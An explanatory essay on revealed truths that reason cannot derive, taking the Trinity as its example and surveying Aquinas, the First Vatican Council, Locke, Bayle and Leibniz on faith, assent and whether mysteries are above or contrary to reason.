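# Revealed Truths Beyond Human Reason as a Precedent for Answers People Cannot Derive

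## What is a revealed truth beyond reason?

The central Christian teaching about God is the doctrine of the Trinity, that one God is three persons: the Father, the Son (who became a human being as Jesus of Nazareth), and the Holy Spirit. Christians have traditionally held that nobody could have worked this out without God revealing it, and that even those who know it do not fully understand it. Jewish, Muslim and Indian thinkers have made comparable claims about teachings of their own. Critics have asked whether anyone can sensibly believe a statement they could neither work out nor fully understand. The Trinity is a good example because theologians were unusually exact about which parts of it they thought were beyond human reason.

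The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Holy See's official summary of Catholic belief, states that the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit are really distinct persons and that each is God "whole and entire". They are therefore neither thirds of God nor three titles for one individual, as one woman may be a mother, a judge and a neighbour. They differ only in their relations to one another: the Father begets the Son, and the Holy Spirit proceeds from the Father (Western churches add "and the Son"). Philosophers still dispute whether these claims can all be true.

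According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Trinity*, Christians already believed that there is only one God and that Jesus is fully divine yet distinct from his Father, and the doctrine of the Trinity is an attempt to keep both commitments. Arius, a priest in Alexandria, gave up the second. He taught that there was a time when the Son did not exist, as the International Theological Commission's *Jesus Christ, Son of God, Saviour* (2025) recounts. The bishops who met at Nicaea in 325 ruled against him and declared the Son "consubstantial" with the Father, meaning of the same substance. A second council, at Constantinople in 381, confessed that the Holy Spirit is worshipped together with them. Christians drew the doctrine from events and writings they took to be God's own communication, not from reflecting on the world in general.

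### Why no one could have worked it out

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar whose writings shaped most later Catholic theology, argued that nobody could have discovered the Trinity by reason alone. In the article *Whether the trinity of the divine persons can be known by natural reason* of his *Summa Theologiae*, he reasons that without God's help people know God only through created things, as they know a cause through its effects. Effects show only what must be true of the cause for it to produce them. But Father, Son and Spirit create by a single shared power. People can therefore infer from the world that there is one creator, but not that the creator is three persons. Similarly, someone who saw only a firm's papers, all stamped with one seal, could not tell whether it had one partner or three.

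This argument explains well why reason would miss the Trinity if the Trinity is real, but it is weaker as a neutral proof because its premise about a single shared power is part of the doctrine.

Some Christians were more hopeful, including the twelfth-century theologian Richard of St Victor, who was confident that "even necessary arguments" existed for such truths. Aquinas considered three such arguments for the Trinity. The first is that God's infinite goodness must give itself infinitely, and so must have an infinite recipient. Aquinas answered that creating something from nothing already shows infinite power, and that a recipient need only receive as much goodness as it can hold. The second is that nobody enjoys a good thing alone, which Aquinas said is true of beings whose own goodness is incomplete. The third is that the human mind, which produces a thought and a love, is an image of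 the Trinity. Aquinas did not accept that intellect is the same sort of thing in God as in people.

Aquinas did think arguments for the Trinity could show that the doctrine fits with other things once someone accepts it, though they could not establish it. He compared them to the astronomy of his day, which explained the motions of the planets with epicycles, circles riding on other circles. This scheme fitted the observations, but Aquinas noted that another might fit them as well, and one later did. He also thought it harmful to present the arguments as proofs, because unbelievers would laugh at their weakness and suppose that Christians believed because of them.

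*Is the Blessed Trinity Naturally Knowable?* argues that Aquinas thought reason could discover the processions and relations within God, and needed God's word only to learn that these relations are persons. But followers of Aquinas have usually held that the whole doctrine is beyond reason, and his flat statement that natural reason cannot reach knowledge of the Trinity seems to support them.

### Revelation, faith and mystery

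Revelation is knowledge that a divine source is held to have communicated to people, as distinct from what they find out for themselves. One can use the term without agreeing that any such communication took place. The *Catholic Encyclopedia*'s *Revelation* defines it from a believer's standpoint, as God communicating a truth to a rational creature by means beyond the ordinary course of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Revelation* (2020), every claim of revelation involves someone who reveals, an audience, a content, and a means. The means may be words, or an event or presence that shows something directly. Many modern theologians prefer to say that God reveals himself rather than a list of statements. But it is hard to see how anyone could come to know God without also learning that some statements about God are true, and the difficulty over reason arises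 with such statements.

Natural reason covers what people can learn by observation and argument without revelation. Assent is accepting a statement as true, whether or not one sees why it is true.

Aquinas understood faith as a kind of assent. *Whether the object of faith can be something seen* distinguishes two ways in which a mind comes to accept something. In the first, the thing itself settles the matter, either at once, as with a self-evident principle, or through a proof. In the second, the thing doesn't settle the matter, and the person chooses a side. They have an opinion if they still fear that the other side may be right, and faith if they are certain. Aquinas's example is the apostle Thomas, who saw a man and believed that the man was God.

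In *Whether to believe is to think with assent*, Aquinas compared faith in this sense with other states of mind. A doubter leans neither way, and someone who suspects leans a little, on slight grounds. A person who has followed a demonstration is firm and has stopped inquiring, because they see the conclusion. A believer is just as firm but sees no better than the doubter, so they go on thinking about what they have already accepted. Believers still have grounds for their assent. They inquire into whether God has spoken, and Aquinas held that they would not believe unless they saw, from signs or something similar, that they ought to. This tradition does not use "faith" in the modern sense of belief without support.

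The word "mystery" comes from a Greek verb meaning to shut or close. In the New Testament it usually refers to something once hidden that God has now disclosed. Theologians use it more narrowly for a truth that reason could not discover and cannot fully understand even after revelation. The *Catholic Encyclopedia*'s *Mystery* (1911) distinguishes this strict sense from two similar cases. The first is things that are unknown only because they are distant, hidden or still in the future, and nobody is in a position to observe them. A strict mystery is beyond reason by its nature, so a better vantage point would not help. The second is the inner nature of things, which nobody completely understands, whether or not the thing is a mystery.

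### Three classes of revealed truth

Some truths that believers count as revealed are not mysteries, because reason could also prove them. God's existence is the standard example. Aquinas divided truths about God into those that reason can reach and those that exceed it. On the usual Catholic view, revelation is still useful for truths that reason can reach, because few people have the time or training for the proofs, and those who attempt them make mistakes.

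Other truths are ones that nobody could discover but anybody can understand once told. The ceremonial rules in the law of Moses are an example. Nobody could work out a particular rule of sacrifice by reflecting on God and the world, since God could have laid down a different one, but the rule is no harder to understand than any other instruction. Ordinary life is full of such truths. For example, nobody can deduce what a friend has decided to do on Thursday, but it's easy to understand when the friend says.

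The Trinity is one of the "absolute" mysteries of Catholic theology, truths that people can neither discover nor fully grasp. People can describe the inner nature of these mysteries only by analogy, using words for things they do understand and accepting that the words fit imperfectly. More information would not remove this limit. *We Don't Know What God Is*, in the *Church Life Journal*, points out that Aquinas held that God's nature stays unknown to people even within the revelation of grace.

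The three classes do not quite cover every case. Catholic theologians have also held that people can establish many of God's attributes by reason without understanding what those attributes are in themselves. Discovering a truth is different from understanding it, and a person may do either without the other.

### Scripture and the First Vatican Council

The idea that God knows and tells people things they could not discover is much older than this vocabulary. In Deuteronomy 29:29, Moses tells Israel that the secret things belong to God, while the revealed things belong to the people and their children, so that they may keep the law. In Isaiah 55:8-9, God's thoughts are as far above the people's thoughts as the heavens are above the earth. In 1 Corinthians 13:12, Paul compares what believers know now to a dim reflection in a mirror and expects that they will later see face to face. These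 verses supplied a distinction between what God keeps secret and what God reveals, a reason to expect that revelation would go beyond human ideas, and a hope that the obscurity would end. None of them contains the later theory, however. Deuteronomy is about commands to carry out, and Isaiah's lines follow a promise of pardon.

The Catholic Church gave the theory its most official form on 24 April 1870, in the First Vatican Council's *Dei Filius* ("Son of God"), a constitution, or formal statement of doctrine. The bishops were writing against rationalists, whom they accused of wanting to replace Christ with the reign of pure reason or nature. They still defended reason, condemning anyone who denied that it can know God with certainty from created things. But they taught that there are two orders of knowledge, which differ in both source and object. People know some things by reason and others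 by faith, and faith includes "mysteries hidden in God" that could not become known without revelation. The bishops also condemned anyone who said that revelation contains no true mysteries and that a well-trained reason could demonstrate every doctrine from natural principles.

The bishops taught that believers who reason with the help of faith can gain a partial but very useful understanding of the mysteries. They can do this by drawing analogies with things they know naturally, and by seeing how the mysteries connect with one another and with the final purpose of human life. But they can never understand the mysteries in the way they understand truths that reason can reach on its own. The mysteries exceed every created intellect, so even after revelation they remain veiled, "wrapped in a certain mist", throughout this life.

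The council taught that Christians believe what God has revealed because of the authority of God, "who can neither deceive nor be deceived", and not because they have perceived its truth by the light of reason. A human witness might always be mistaken or lying, even if the chance is slight. The bishops held that God could neither err nor lie, so whatever he has revealed must be true.

Almost everything now depends on the first step, that God has said it. The bishops did appeal to evidence for this step. They pointed to miracles, fulfilled prophecies, and the spread, holiness and endurance of the Church, and they insisted that the assent of faith is "by no means a blind movement". Theologians call such evidence the motives of credibility, and it concerns where a message came from. A miracle, if one occurred, might show that a prophet speaks for God, but it would not show how one God can be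 three persons.

### Four things a believer may lack

People who say that a believer "does not know why" a doctrine is true may mean several different things.

A believer may lack a derivation of a revealed truth, meaning a route to it from things already known. Notes on Aquinas in the University of Notre Dame's *Treatise on Faith* contrast this with geometry. A geometer knows a theorem through its demonstration, whereas a believer accepts a revealed truth only as something God has revealed. A pupil who takes a theorem on trust could get the proof from a teacher, but a believer has no teacher to ask about the Trinity because, according to the council, no created mind has a derivation of it.

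A claim can be hard to derive but easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it in a minute. No such test exists for the Trinity. If Aquinas was right about creation, no observation of the world could favour three persons over one. Reason could still count against the doctrine by showing it to be impossible, and Aquinas accepted that its defenders must be able to answer that charge.

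A believer may also lack an explanation for a revealed truth. A Catholic manual on the website Thomistica gives memory as an everyday example. People know that they remember scenes they once witnessed, though they may have no idea how, and nobody thinks this is a reason to doubt that they remember. A believer may likewise accept that the Father begets the Son while the Spirit proceeds, without being able to say why the two should differ. This is the most ordinary of the four lacks, and it is hard to see it as an objection to faith in particular.

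The last is a grasp of what the statement means. The Church took "substance" and "person" from philosophy and, according to the Catechism, gave them a new and unprecedented meaning in order to speak of something beyond human understanding. A believer can know much of what the doctrine rules out, such as three gods or one person under three names, and still have no clear idea of what a "person" in God is. People can lack this grasp to different degrees. It is the most serious of the four to lack, because someone who grasped nothing at all would have no statement to believe.

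The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trinity* (2009) lists four senses in which people call the doctrine a mystery. Three of them fit a revealed truth beyond reason: nobody could know the doctrine without revelation, nobody can fully explain it, and nobody fully understands the sentences that state it. The fourth, that the doctrine appears to contradict itself, is more an objection to the doctrine than a limit on what believers can know or understand.

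Oracle knowledge consists of correct answers that people accept on the word of a source whose reasoning they cannot follow. It is named after the shrines where the ancients put questions to a god. The holder never has a derivation, and often has no explanation either, because the answer arrives without its reasons. Whether the holder can check the answer depends on the question. The two factors of 8,633, for example, can be checked by multiplying them. The holder normally understands what the answer means. Someone who learns from an oracle that a certain large number is prime knows exactly what they have been told. Oracle knowledge is therefore most like the revealed truths that people understand once they hear them. The Trinity is a more extreme case, because its meaning is also partly beyond people's understanding.

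Two features of the Christian account fit the definition less easily. First, Aquinas, following the fifth-century bishop Augustine, held that God knows without any process of thinking, so strictly speaking there is no divine reasoning for people to fail to follow. Second, Christians expect to rely on faith only in this life. They hope that after death they will see God directly, in what is called the beatific vision, and will then see for themselves what they had accepted on God's word.

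## Why did Aquinas hold that people should believe what they cannot prove?

Aquinas gave his fullest defense of believing what one cannot prove in the opening chapters of the *Summa Contra Gentiles* (*Summa Against the Gentiles*), written between 1259 and 1264. The "gentiles" were people outside the Christian faith. Aquinas explained that he could argue with Jews from the Old Testament and with Christian heretics from the New. Muslims and pagans accepted neither, so with them he had to use natural reason, which everyone has to accept, though he said it has its failings where God is concerned. He therefore had to use reason to persuade people that some truths are beyond reason and that they would do well to accept those truths.

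Scholars still disagree about whether the book is philosophy or theology. According to *Natural Reason in the Contra Gentiles*, those who read it as theology point to what seems to be its original title, which refers to the truth of the Catholic faith against the errors of unbelievers. The arguments for revelation look stronger as a believer's explanation of their own position than as an attempt to persuade outsiders, because several assume that God has spoken.

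### Preambles and articles

Aquinas thought that faith presupposes the truths about God that reason can prove, so he called them the preambles of faith. His usual examples are that God exists and that there is only one God, and he thought philosophers had already proved both. The articles of faith, such as the Trinity, are revealed truths that reason cannot prove. The philosopher Alfred Freddoso, in *The Necessity for Revelation*, explains that anyone who accepts the articles must accept them on faith, whereas people could in principle prove the preambles in this life.

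Aquinas's main argument that there are truths about God people cannot prove begins with how they come to know things. What someone can prove about a thing depends on how well they understand what it is. A person who fully understood what a triangle is could work out that its angles add up to two right angles, and in Aquinas's view could work out every other truth about triangles too. But human knowledge starts from the senses, and nobody can see or touch God. People know him only through his effects, which, as in Aquinas's argument about the Trinity, do not show what he is. As Freddoso puts it, people have no reason to think that there is nothing more to God's nature than what it takes to create this world.

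Aquinas also argued from ordinary ignorance. People are unaware of many properties of the things around them and usually cannot fully explain the properties they do observe, so they should hardly expect to find out everything about God. Freddoso considers this argument as convincing today as it was in the thirteenth century, despite the progress of science. It does make it likely that there is more to God than anyone has discovered. But people have often overcome their ignorance of physical things by further study, and Aquinas held that no amount of study would lead anyone to the Trinity. He needed the argument from the senses to establish such a permanent limit.

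### The ranking of intellects

Aquinas then argued that a person with a sharper intellect understands many things that another person cannot grasp. His example in the *Summa Contra Gentiles* is an uneducated countryman who cannot follow the subtleties of philosophy. He held that an angel, a created mind without a body, surpasses the best philosopher by more than the philosopher surpasses the countryman, since the two men belong to the same species. God surpasses the angel by even more.

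This order follows from Aquinas's account of how creatures know God. Every created mind knows God through something God has made, and a nobler effect gives better knowledge of its cause. Human beings start from the objects of the senses and work up to their own souls. An angel starts from its own nature, which is nobler than either. But no creature is equal to the power that made it, so even an angel does not know by its natural powers what God is. Only God's intellect is equal to God's nature, so only God understands himself completely.

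Aquinas concluded that a countryman would be very foolish to call a philosopher's statements false just because he could not understand them. He thought it even more foolish to suspect a divine revelation of being false just because reason could not investigate it.

This is a good argument against treating one's own failure to understand a statement as proof that it is false. Most people already avoid that mistake in mathematics and medicine. Someone who doubts that angels exist can still use the argument, because it needs only the idea of a mind that exceeds human minds by more than human minds exceed one another.

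However, the argument addresses people who doubt what God has revealed, while most doubters question whether God revealed it at all. Suppose two strangers arrive in the countryman's village, a philosopher and a fraud who talks impressive nonsense, and he can follow neither. The ranking of intellects gives him a reason not to dismiss the philosopher for being hard to follow, but the same reason applies to the fraud. To tell them apart, he needs other evidence, such as their reputations or their answers to questions he can judge for himself. He could also ask another philosopher, but no human being can check the doctrine of the Trinity for him.

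The ranking therefore supports the claim that some truths are beyond human understanding, but it gives no reason to think that a particular message contains one. Joseph Rickaby, a Jesuit who translated the work into English, similarly wrote in a note on this passage that the man might more reasonably suspect that no angels had delivered the message, and that the whole difficulty of faith lies there. Aquinas concluded only that people should not immediately reject a statement about God because reason cannot investigate it. He relied mainly on miracles to support the further claim that God had spoken.

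### Why reveal what people could prove?

Aquinas argued that God had good reason to reveal his existence even if reason can prove it, because leaving such truths to inquiry would have three bad results. He describes them in the chapter that Rickaby's translation, *Of God and His Creatures*, titles an "advantage" of faith.

Aquinas argued that if people had to rely on reason alone, few would know that God exists. Some have no aptitude for study, some have property and business to look after, and some are lazy. The study is also long, because nearly all of philosophy leads up to the knowledge of God, and metaphysics, which deals with him, comes last. Those who finished would be old by then, partly because the subject is so deep and partly because young people are too unsettled by their passions to study it well. What they learned would be mixed with error, because people mistake bad arguments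 for proofs. They also doubt good proofs when they see people with a reputation for wisdom disagree. Aquinas concluded that God had been merciful in telling people to hold these truths on faith, so that everyone could easily share in them without doubt or error.

This argument does not belittle reason, just as publishing tide tables does not belittle mathematics, even though a sailor with enough mathematics could calculate the tides. Freddoso remarks that almost every believer accepts even the preambles on faith, so the argument applies to far more people than one might expect.

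Rickaby considered whether people might instead take their theology on trust from philosophers, as they rely on lawyers to protect their property. He answered that philosophers disagree about religion too much to be suitable guides. But prophets and religious teachers disagree as well, and someone who cannot judge between philosophers may be no better at judging between prophets or religious teachers. Revelation saves people trouble only if recognising a true revelation is easier than proving that God exists.

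Accepting God's existence on God's word also need not be circular. A person who trusts God's word must believe that there is a God, but they need not have believed it beforehand, because people sometimes learn of a speaker and a message together. Someone who receives a letter from an unknown uncle learns at the same time that they have an uncle and that he is coming to stay. They still need a reason to think the letter is genuine, and they cannot get it just by rereading the uncle's assurances.

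### What people gain from truths they cannot prove

Aquinas next considered an objection to revealing the articles of faith. Since God provides for each creature according to its nature, the objection goes, he should give human minds only what they can investigate. He answered by describing what people gain from being told more than that.

One reason is that such belief teaches people to want something better than this life offers. Aquinas believed that God intends people for a happiness greater than any they can experience now. He thought they must hear of things beyond their present reach if they are to seek it, because nobody tries hard to get something they have never heard of. Another reason is that such belief gives people a truer idea of God. As Freddoso reports the argument, people know God truly only when they believe that he is beyond anything they could think of on their own, and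 doctrines they cannot comprehend remind them of this.

Such doctrines also discourage presumption, which Aquinas called the mother of error. Some people, he wrote, are so confident in their abilities that they think they can measure the whole nature of God, and they judge what is true or false by how it seems to them. Aquinas hoped that truths beyond their understanding would lead them to inquire more modestly.

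Finally, Aquinas held that even a slight knowledge of the highest things greatly improves and delights the mind. He cited Aristotle, who rejected the advice that mortals should confine themselves to mortal matters. Aristotle also said that people value the little they can learn about higher beings above all their knowledge of lower ones.

These benefits answer the objection Aquinas raised by explaining why a good God might tell people things they cannot prove, but they are not evidence that God has done so. Some of them do not even require the doctrines to be true, since a person could become more modest by struggling with a false doctrine they took to be profound. However, the benefit Aquinas saw in imperfect knowledge of the highest things does depend on the message being genuine, because a falsehood about God is not knowledge of him.

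Aquinas was as concerned about gullibility as about pride. He went on to ask whether it is frivolous to assent to such doctrines, and his answer in *Of God and His Creatures* begins with the miracles he thought God had provided as proof.

### Why Aquinas thought faith and reason could not conflict

Aquinas argued that a person who believes a revealed truth without proof will never meet a proof that it is false. He held that the principles reason knows by nature are so clearly true that nobody can even think of them as false, and that what God has revealed must also be true. Only a falsehood can be contrary to a truth, so revelation cannot be contrary to those principles.

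Aquinas also argued that whatever an honest teacher puts into a pupil's mind is part of what the teacher knows. God made human nature, and with it the principles that people know naturally, so these principles are part of God's own wisdom. A message that contradicted them would contradict that wisdom and could not come from God. Aquinas also thought that contradictory instructions would prevent the mind from reaching the truth, and that God could not want this.

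Aquinas concluded that arguments against the faith are not real proofs and can be answered, and he thought philosophy alone could provide the answers. Freddoso lists several ways an apparent conflict might be resolved. Someone may show that the argument is less certain than it looked, that the supposed doctrine is not a certain part of the faith, or that the two are compatible. People can be wrong about what God has revealed, so Aquinas's principle leaves room for reason to correct religious opinions.

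The principle is hard to dispute if God is truthful, but people can apply it in two directions. Someone who is sure that God revealed a doctrine will conclude that every argument against it contains a mistake, even if they cannot find one, while someone who is sure of an argument against the doctrine will conclude that God did not reveal it. Aquinas's reasoning does not settle which conclusion an undecided person should draw, because that depends on whether they have better grounds for thinking that God revealed the doctrine or that the argument is sound.

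Aquinas still wanted believers to reason about the articles of faith, so long as they did not mistake their arguments for proofs. In *Of God and His Creatures* he explains that created things bear some likeness to God, so people can find comparisons that are true but incomplete.

### How theology borrows its principles

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asked whether theology is a science, by which he meant a body of knowledge that proves its conclusions from principles. Theology seems not to qualify, because its principles, the articles of faith, are not self-evident and many people deny them.

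Aquinas argued in *Whether Sacred Doctrine is a Science* that not every science has to establish its own principles. Arithmetic and geometry begin from principles that people can know by the natural light of reason. Other sciences take theirs from a higher science, as perspective does from geometry and music from arithmetic. Theology likewise takes its principles from the knowledge that belongs to God and to the blessed in heaven.

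The comparison with music made sense at the time because medieval theorists described musical intervals as ratios of whole numbers. An octave was 2:1, a fifth was 3:2 and a whole tone was 9:8. To divide a tone into two equal steps, a musician would need a ratio that gives 9:8 when multiplied by itself. Arithmeticians could prove that no ratio of whole numbers does this. A musician who had never followed the proof could accept the result from them and reason strictly about scales, and the conclusions would be as reliable as the borrowed result.

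However, a theologian cannot study God's knowledge the way a musician can study arithmetic. In *Super Boetium de Trinitate*, his commentary on the Roman philosopher Boethius's treatise on the Trinity, Aquinas compared believers to beginners in other sciences, who have to accept some things before they can understand them. But he acknowledged that nobody knows or understands the principles of faith in this life, so believers have to wait until death to understand them.

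The musician also has ordinary evidence that arithmeticians know their subject, since people can test their results with pebbles and arithmeticians agree with one another. The comparison with music explains well how a person can reason carefully from premises taken on trust, and so how theology can be a disciplined subject, but it does much less to show that the premises deserve that trust.

### Knowing and believing the same thing

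Aquinas held that a person cannot know and believe the same thing at the same time. He took faith to be firm assent to something a person does not see to be true, and nobody can both see a truth and not see it. A pupil who accepted Pythagoras's theorem on her teacher's word stops believing it, in this sense, once she follows the proof.

However, different people can hold the same truth in different ways. A philosopher who has proved that God exists knows it, while a farmer who has never seen the proof, or could not follow it, may accept it on faith. Because Aquinas thought God's existence could be proved, he counted it as a preamble to the articles of faith rather than as one of them. He thought no one could prove the Trinity, so even the most learned theologian has to accept it on faith.

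Aquinas's rule seems too strict for some ordinary cases. Someone who has worked through a long proof may reasonably be surer of the result after an expert confirms it. Aquinas himself remarked that people doubt even accurate demonstrations. He could reply that a person who still doubts the conclusion has not seen that it is true, and so does not yet know it. But then fewer people know things by proof than one might think, and even philosophers may need faith for some of the preambles.

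Aquinas did not think believers should avoid proofs to protect their faith. Proving a preamble of faith leaves a person with less to take on faith, but someone who loves God would still be willing to believe it without the proof, so Aquinas held that they lose no merit by understanding it.

### What the will contributes

Believers do not see that a doctrine is true, so something other than the doctrine must explain why they assent to it firmly. Aquinas thought that the will moves the intellect to assent. On his account, a person sees some good in believing and chooses to trust the speaker.

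In Freddoso's general account of faith, a person assents to a statement that is not evident to them, because they regard it as the teaching of someone in a position to know. Their will prompts them to do so, out of trust and for the sake of some good. Children often believe their parents in this way, and patients their doctors. In Christian faith, the person trusts God, the good is everlasting happiness, and God's grace helps the will. Aquinas thought that believing could earn merit because the will prompts it, whereas nobody deserves credit for accepting a proof they could not resist.

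Aquinas also held that faith is less certain than knowledge in one way and more certain in another. Freddoso explains that faith does not settle a believer's mind as a proof would. Yet believers may hold to their faith more firmly than to things they see, because they trust God more than their own judgement and because more is at stake. Freddoso mentions the martyrs, whose deaths show how firmly people can believe. But people have also died for religions that contradict one another, so such firmness is not evidence that a belief is true.

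Present-day scholars disagree about what the will adds. If the evidence that God has spoken justifies firm belief, the will seems to add nothing. If the evidence is too weak, the will seems to supply the missing confidence, which people usually call wishful thinking.

Aquinas's writings support more than one answer. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that believers have enough to lead them to believe, but not enough to give them knowledge. They are led by the authority of God's teaching, which miracles confirm, and even more by an inward prompting from God. He also says that the evidence of the signs compels demons to believe, which makes that evidence sound very strong. But in *De Veritate*, a set of disputed questions on truth, he says that the promise of eternal life moves the will to assent even though the intellect is not moved by anything it understands. In that passage, belief seems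 to depend mainly on the will.

Some readers of Aquinas think that the signs are evidence enough to make it reasonable to accept that God has spoken, and that the will adds the trust a person needs to assent without reservation. Freddoso comes close to this view when he says that people can recognise, at least in retrospect, many signs that it was not credulous to accept the mysteries. This reading is the easiest to defend to a non-Christian. It is less convincing about believers who have never examined the evidence, and it does not easily explain why their assent should be so much firmer than the evidence is.

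Eleonore Stump, in *Aquinas on Faith and Goodness* (1991), gives the will a larger role. On her reading, believers desire the goodness in what faith offers, and this leads them to assent where the evidence alone would not settle the matter. She answers the charge of wishful thinking from Aquinas's metaphysics. He held that being and goodness are the same thing under different descriptions, so perfect goodness must also be perfect being. If he is right, a desire for perfect goodness leads people towards something real, unlike a desire to be rich, which is no guide to whether one is rich.

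John Jenkins, in *Knowledge and Faith in Thomas Aquinas* (1997), thinks both approaches leave out too much of what Aquinas said about grace. He argues that God gives believers the ability to recognise the articles as divinely revealed without having to infer this from signs. Their assent is well founded if the ability comes from God, even if they cannot prove it.

Stump and Jenkins can both explain how a farmer who knows nothing about the historical evidence might believe reasonably, but each explanation works only if much of Aquinas's theology is true. If there is no perfect goodness, or if no grace is at work, the farmer's belief loses the support they describe. A sincere follower of a false revelation might have the same desire and the same sense of recognition, and could not tell from these alone that the revelation was false.

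## Can a truth be above reason without contradicting it?

Aquinas was sure that nobody would ever prove a revealed doctrine false, but critics of Christianity have often thought they could disprove the Trinity with a short argument. Christians have usually answered that the Trinity is above reason but not contrary to it. A statement is above reason if reason cannot establish it or fully grasp it, and contrary to reason if reason shows that it is false.

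In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke sorted statements into three classes. A statement is according to reason if people can find it true or probable by reasoning from what they learn through their senses and by reflecting on their own minds. His example is that one God exists. A statement is above reason if people cannot derive its truth or probability in this way, and his example is that the dead will rise. A statement is contrary to reason if it is inconsistent with people's clear and distinct ideas, and his example is that more than one God exists.

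The resurrection is an easy case, because anyone can understand the claim that the dead will live again, and it does not seem to contradict itself. The Trinity is harder. Locke classed the existence of more than one God as contrary to reason, and three persons who are each God look very much like more than one God. Locke also saw that the distinction was easy to abuse. He complained that every sect gladly uses reason as far as it helps, and then declares that the matter is one of faith and above reason.

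### The Trinity as a problem in logic

Philosophers often state the problem with a few short sentences. Leaving out the Holy Spirit for simplicity, a Christian seems committed to these four:

1. The Father is God.
2. The Son is God.
3. The Father is not the Son.
4. There is exactly one God.

The word "is" can express identity, as in "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", where one man has two names. Identity works in both directions, so if Twain is Clemens, then Clemens is Twain. It also carries over, so if Twain is Clemens, and Clemens is the man who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, then Twain is the man who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. If the first two sentences express identity, then the Father = God and God = the Son. It follows that the Father = the Son, which contradicts the third sentence.

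The word "is" can also describe something, as in "Anna is a doctor". Philosophers call this predication. If Anna is a doctor, Ben is a doctor, and Anna is not Ben, there are at least two doctors. Similarly, if the Father is a god, the Son is a god, and the Father is not the Son, there are at least two gods, which contradicts the fourth sentence.

A Christian might reply that the Father and the Son are divine without each being *a god*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the Trinity describes a version of this reply by the philosopher Stephen Layman, who points out that a hand can be human without being a human being. Layman holds that, strictly speaking, only the community of the three persons is God. This removes the contradiction, but it implies that the Father is not strictly God, which would surprise many Christians.

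Beau Branson, another philosopher the article covers, argues that every solution that avoids heresy must either give "is God" more than one meaning or count the persons by some relation other than ordinary identity.

### Double truth

A more drastic response is to say that a doctrine can be false in philosophy and true in theology. Critics accused some followers of Averroes, the twelfth-century Muslim commentator on Aristotle, of believing this. These philosophers thought Aristotle's principles proved that each person's soul dies with the body, or that all human beings share a single intellect, but they also said they accepted the Church's teaching that every soul is immortal. The bishop of Paris had made a similar accusation against teachers at the city's university in 1277.

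Pope Leo X, with the approval of the Fifth Lateran Council, condemned these views of the soul on 19 December 1513. In his decree, he complained of people who called them "true at least according to philosophy", replied that "truth cannot contradict truth", and declared every statement contrary to the faith totally false. He also ordered philosophers who taught such arguments in public to do everything they could to refute them, adding that all the solutions were available. Averroes himself had also held that truth does not oppose truth, and thought scripture had to be read figuratively where it seemed to conflict with a proof.

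Some of those accused of teaching double truth may have meant something more innocent. A historian can explain that according to Ptolemy the sun goes round the earth, without believing that it does. A lecturer could explain that according to Aristotle the soul is mortal, meaning only that this follows from Aristotle's principles. Double truth requires the lecturer to add that the soul really is mortal and also really is immortal. The more innocent position is still uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that Aristotle's principles are true and that the conclusion follows from them.

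Aquinas had relied on the same principle as Leo. The decree does not explain what believers should do if they are sure an argument against a doctrine contains a mistake but cannot find it.

### Bayle's case that reason loses

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who lived in exile in Rotterdam, thought Christians were in this position. His main example was evil. He wrote that reason shows everything comes from one perfect God. But the Manichaeans, an ancient sect who believed in a good power and an evil one, could ask how a world with suffering and crime could come from a perfect God. Bayle thought philosophy had no answer, and concluded that people should believe in God's perfection anyway, as they believe in the Trinity. In *The Conformity of Faith with Reason* (2011), Antognazza calls this Bayle's ostensible position, since it is not certain that he meant it.

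Bayle also argued that defenders of the mysteries must always fail, because everyone agrees that the mysteries are above reason, and no one can use reason to answer objections to a doctrine that is above it. To answer an objection, a defender would have to grasp the mystery by reason, compare it with reason's first principles, and find that the two agree. But if a defender could do this, the mystery would not be above reason.

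Bayle thought the debate was unequal because the critic argues from ideas that both sides understand, while the defender replies with distinctions as obscure as the doctrine itself. He thought a mystery can be contrary to human reason as well as above it, though he did not think God sees any conflict between the mysteries and reason. He compared this to a square tower that looks round from far away. The distance hides the tower's real shape and also makes the viewer see a shape incompatible with it.

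### Leibniz's reply

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Bayle in the preliminary discourse to his *Theodicy* (1710). As Antognazza explains, Leibniz accused Bayle of confusing four things people may do with a doctrine.

Leibniz held that Christians can explain and uphold the mysteries but can neither comprehend nor prove them. People *explain* a mystery when they say enough about it for the words to mean something. Leibniz thought an analogy was sufficient, and he compared the union of God and man in Christ to the union of soul and body. People *uphold* a mystery when they answer the objections to it. To *comprehend* a mystery, they would need to have clear and complete ideas of everything in it and see how it comes about. To *prove* it by pure reason, they would have to derive it from its causes or its nature, and Leibniz thought that anyone who could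 do this would also comprehend it.

Bayle's general argument assumes that answering an objection to a mystery requires understanding the mystery. The argument fails if understanding the objection is enough, which it may be. A juror can see that the prosecutor's case depends on an unreliable witness without knowing who committed the crime. Likewise, a person can find a false premise in an argument against the Trinity without understanding how God is three persons.

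Leibniz then argued that the critic has the burden of proof. He borrowed the legal idea of a presumption, something a court accepts as true until someone proves the contrary. The defender of a mystery admits that it is not evident and does not have to make it so. The critic claims to prove that the mystery is impossible, so the critic has to establish every premise. The defender may deny a doubtful premise and wait for an argument. Leibniz compared the defender to the commander of a besieged town, who can stay behind the walls while the attackers try to break through.

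Leibniz also limited what counted as a successful attack on a mystery. Some truths are logically necessary, so denying them leads to a contradiction. Others are only physically necessary, because they describe the usual course of nature, which God could change. Leibniz thought a doctrine was contrary to reason only if it conflicted with logically necessary truths. The Socinians, Christians who rejected the Trinity, argued that nature contains no single being that is three persons. Leibniz agreed but replied that such evidence can only make the Trinity improbable. He admitted that the mysteries are improbable if one ignores the evidence that God revealed them.

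Leibniz was much stricter than Bayle about unanswerable objections. He argued that an objection nobody could possibly answer would prove a doctrine false. If faith triumphed over such objections, he wrote, its triumph would be like bonfires lit after a defeat. He applied the same standard to the Trinity. Some theologians had said that God is an exception to the rule that things identical to the same thing are identical to each other. Leibniz thought this concession was disastrous, because nobody could reason with certainty if the rule failed. He argued instead that the word "God" changes its meaning, referring to the divine substance when Christians say that there is one God, and to a person who has that substance when they say that the Son is God.

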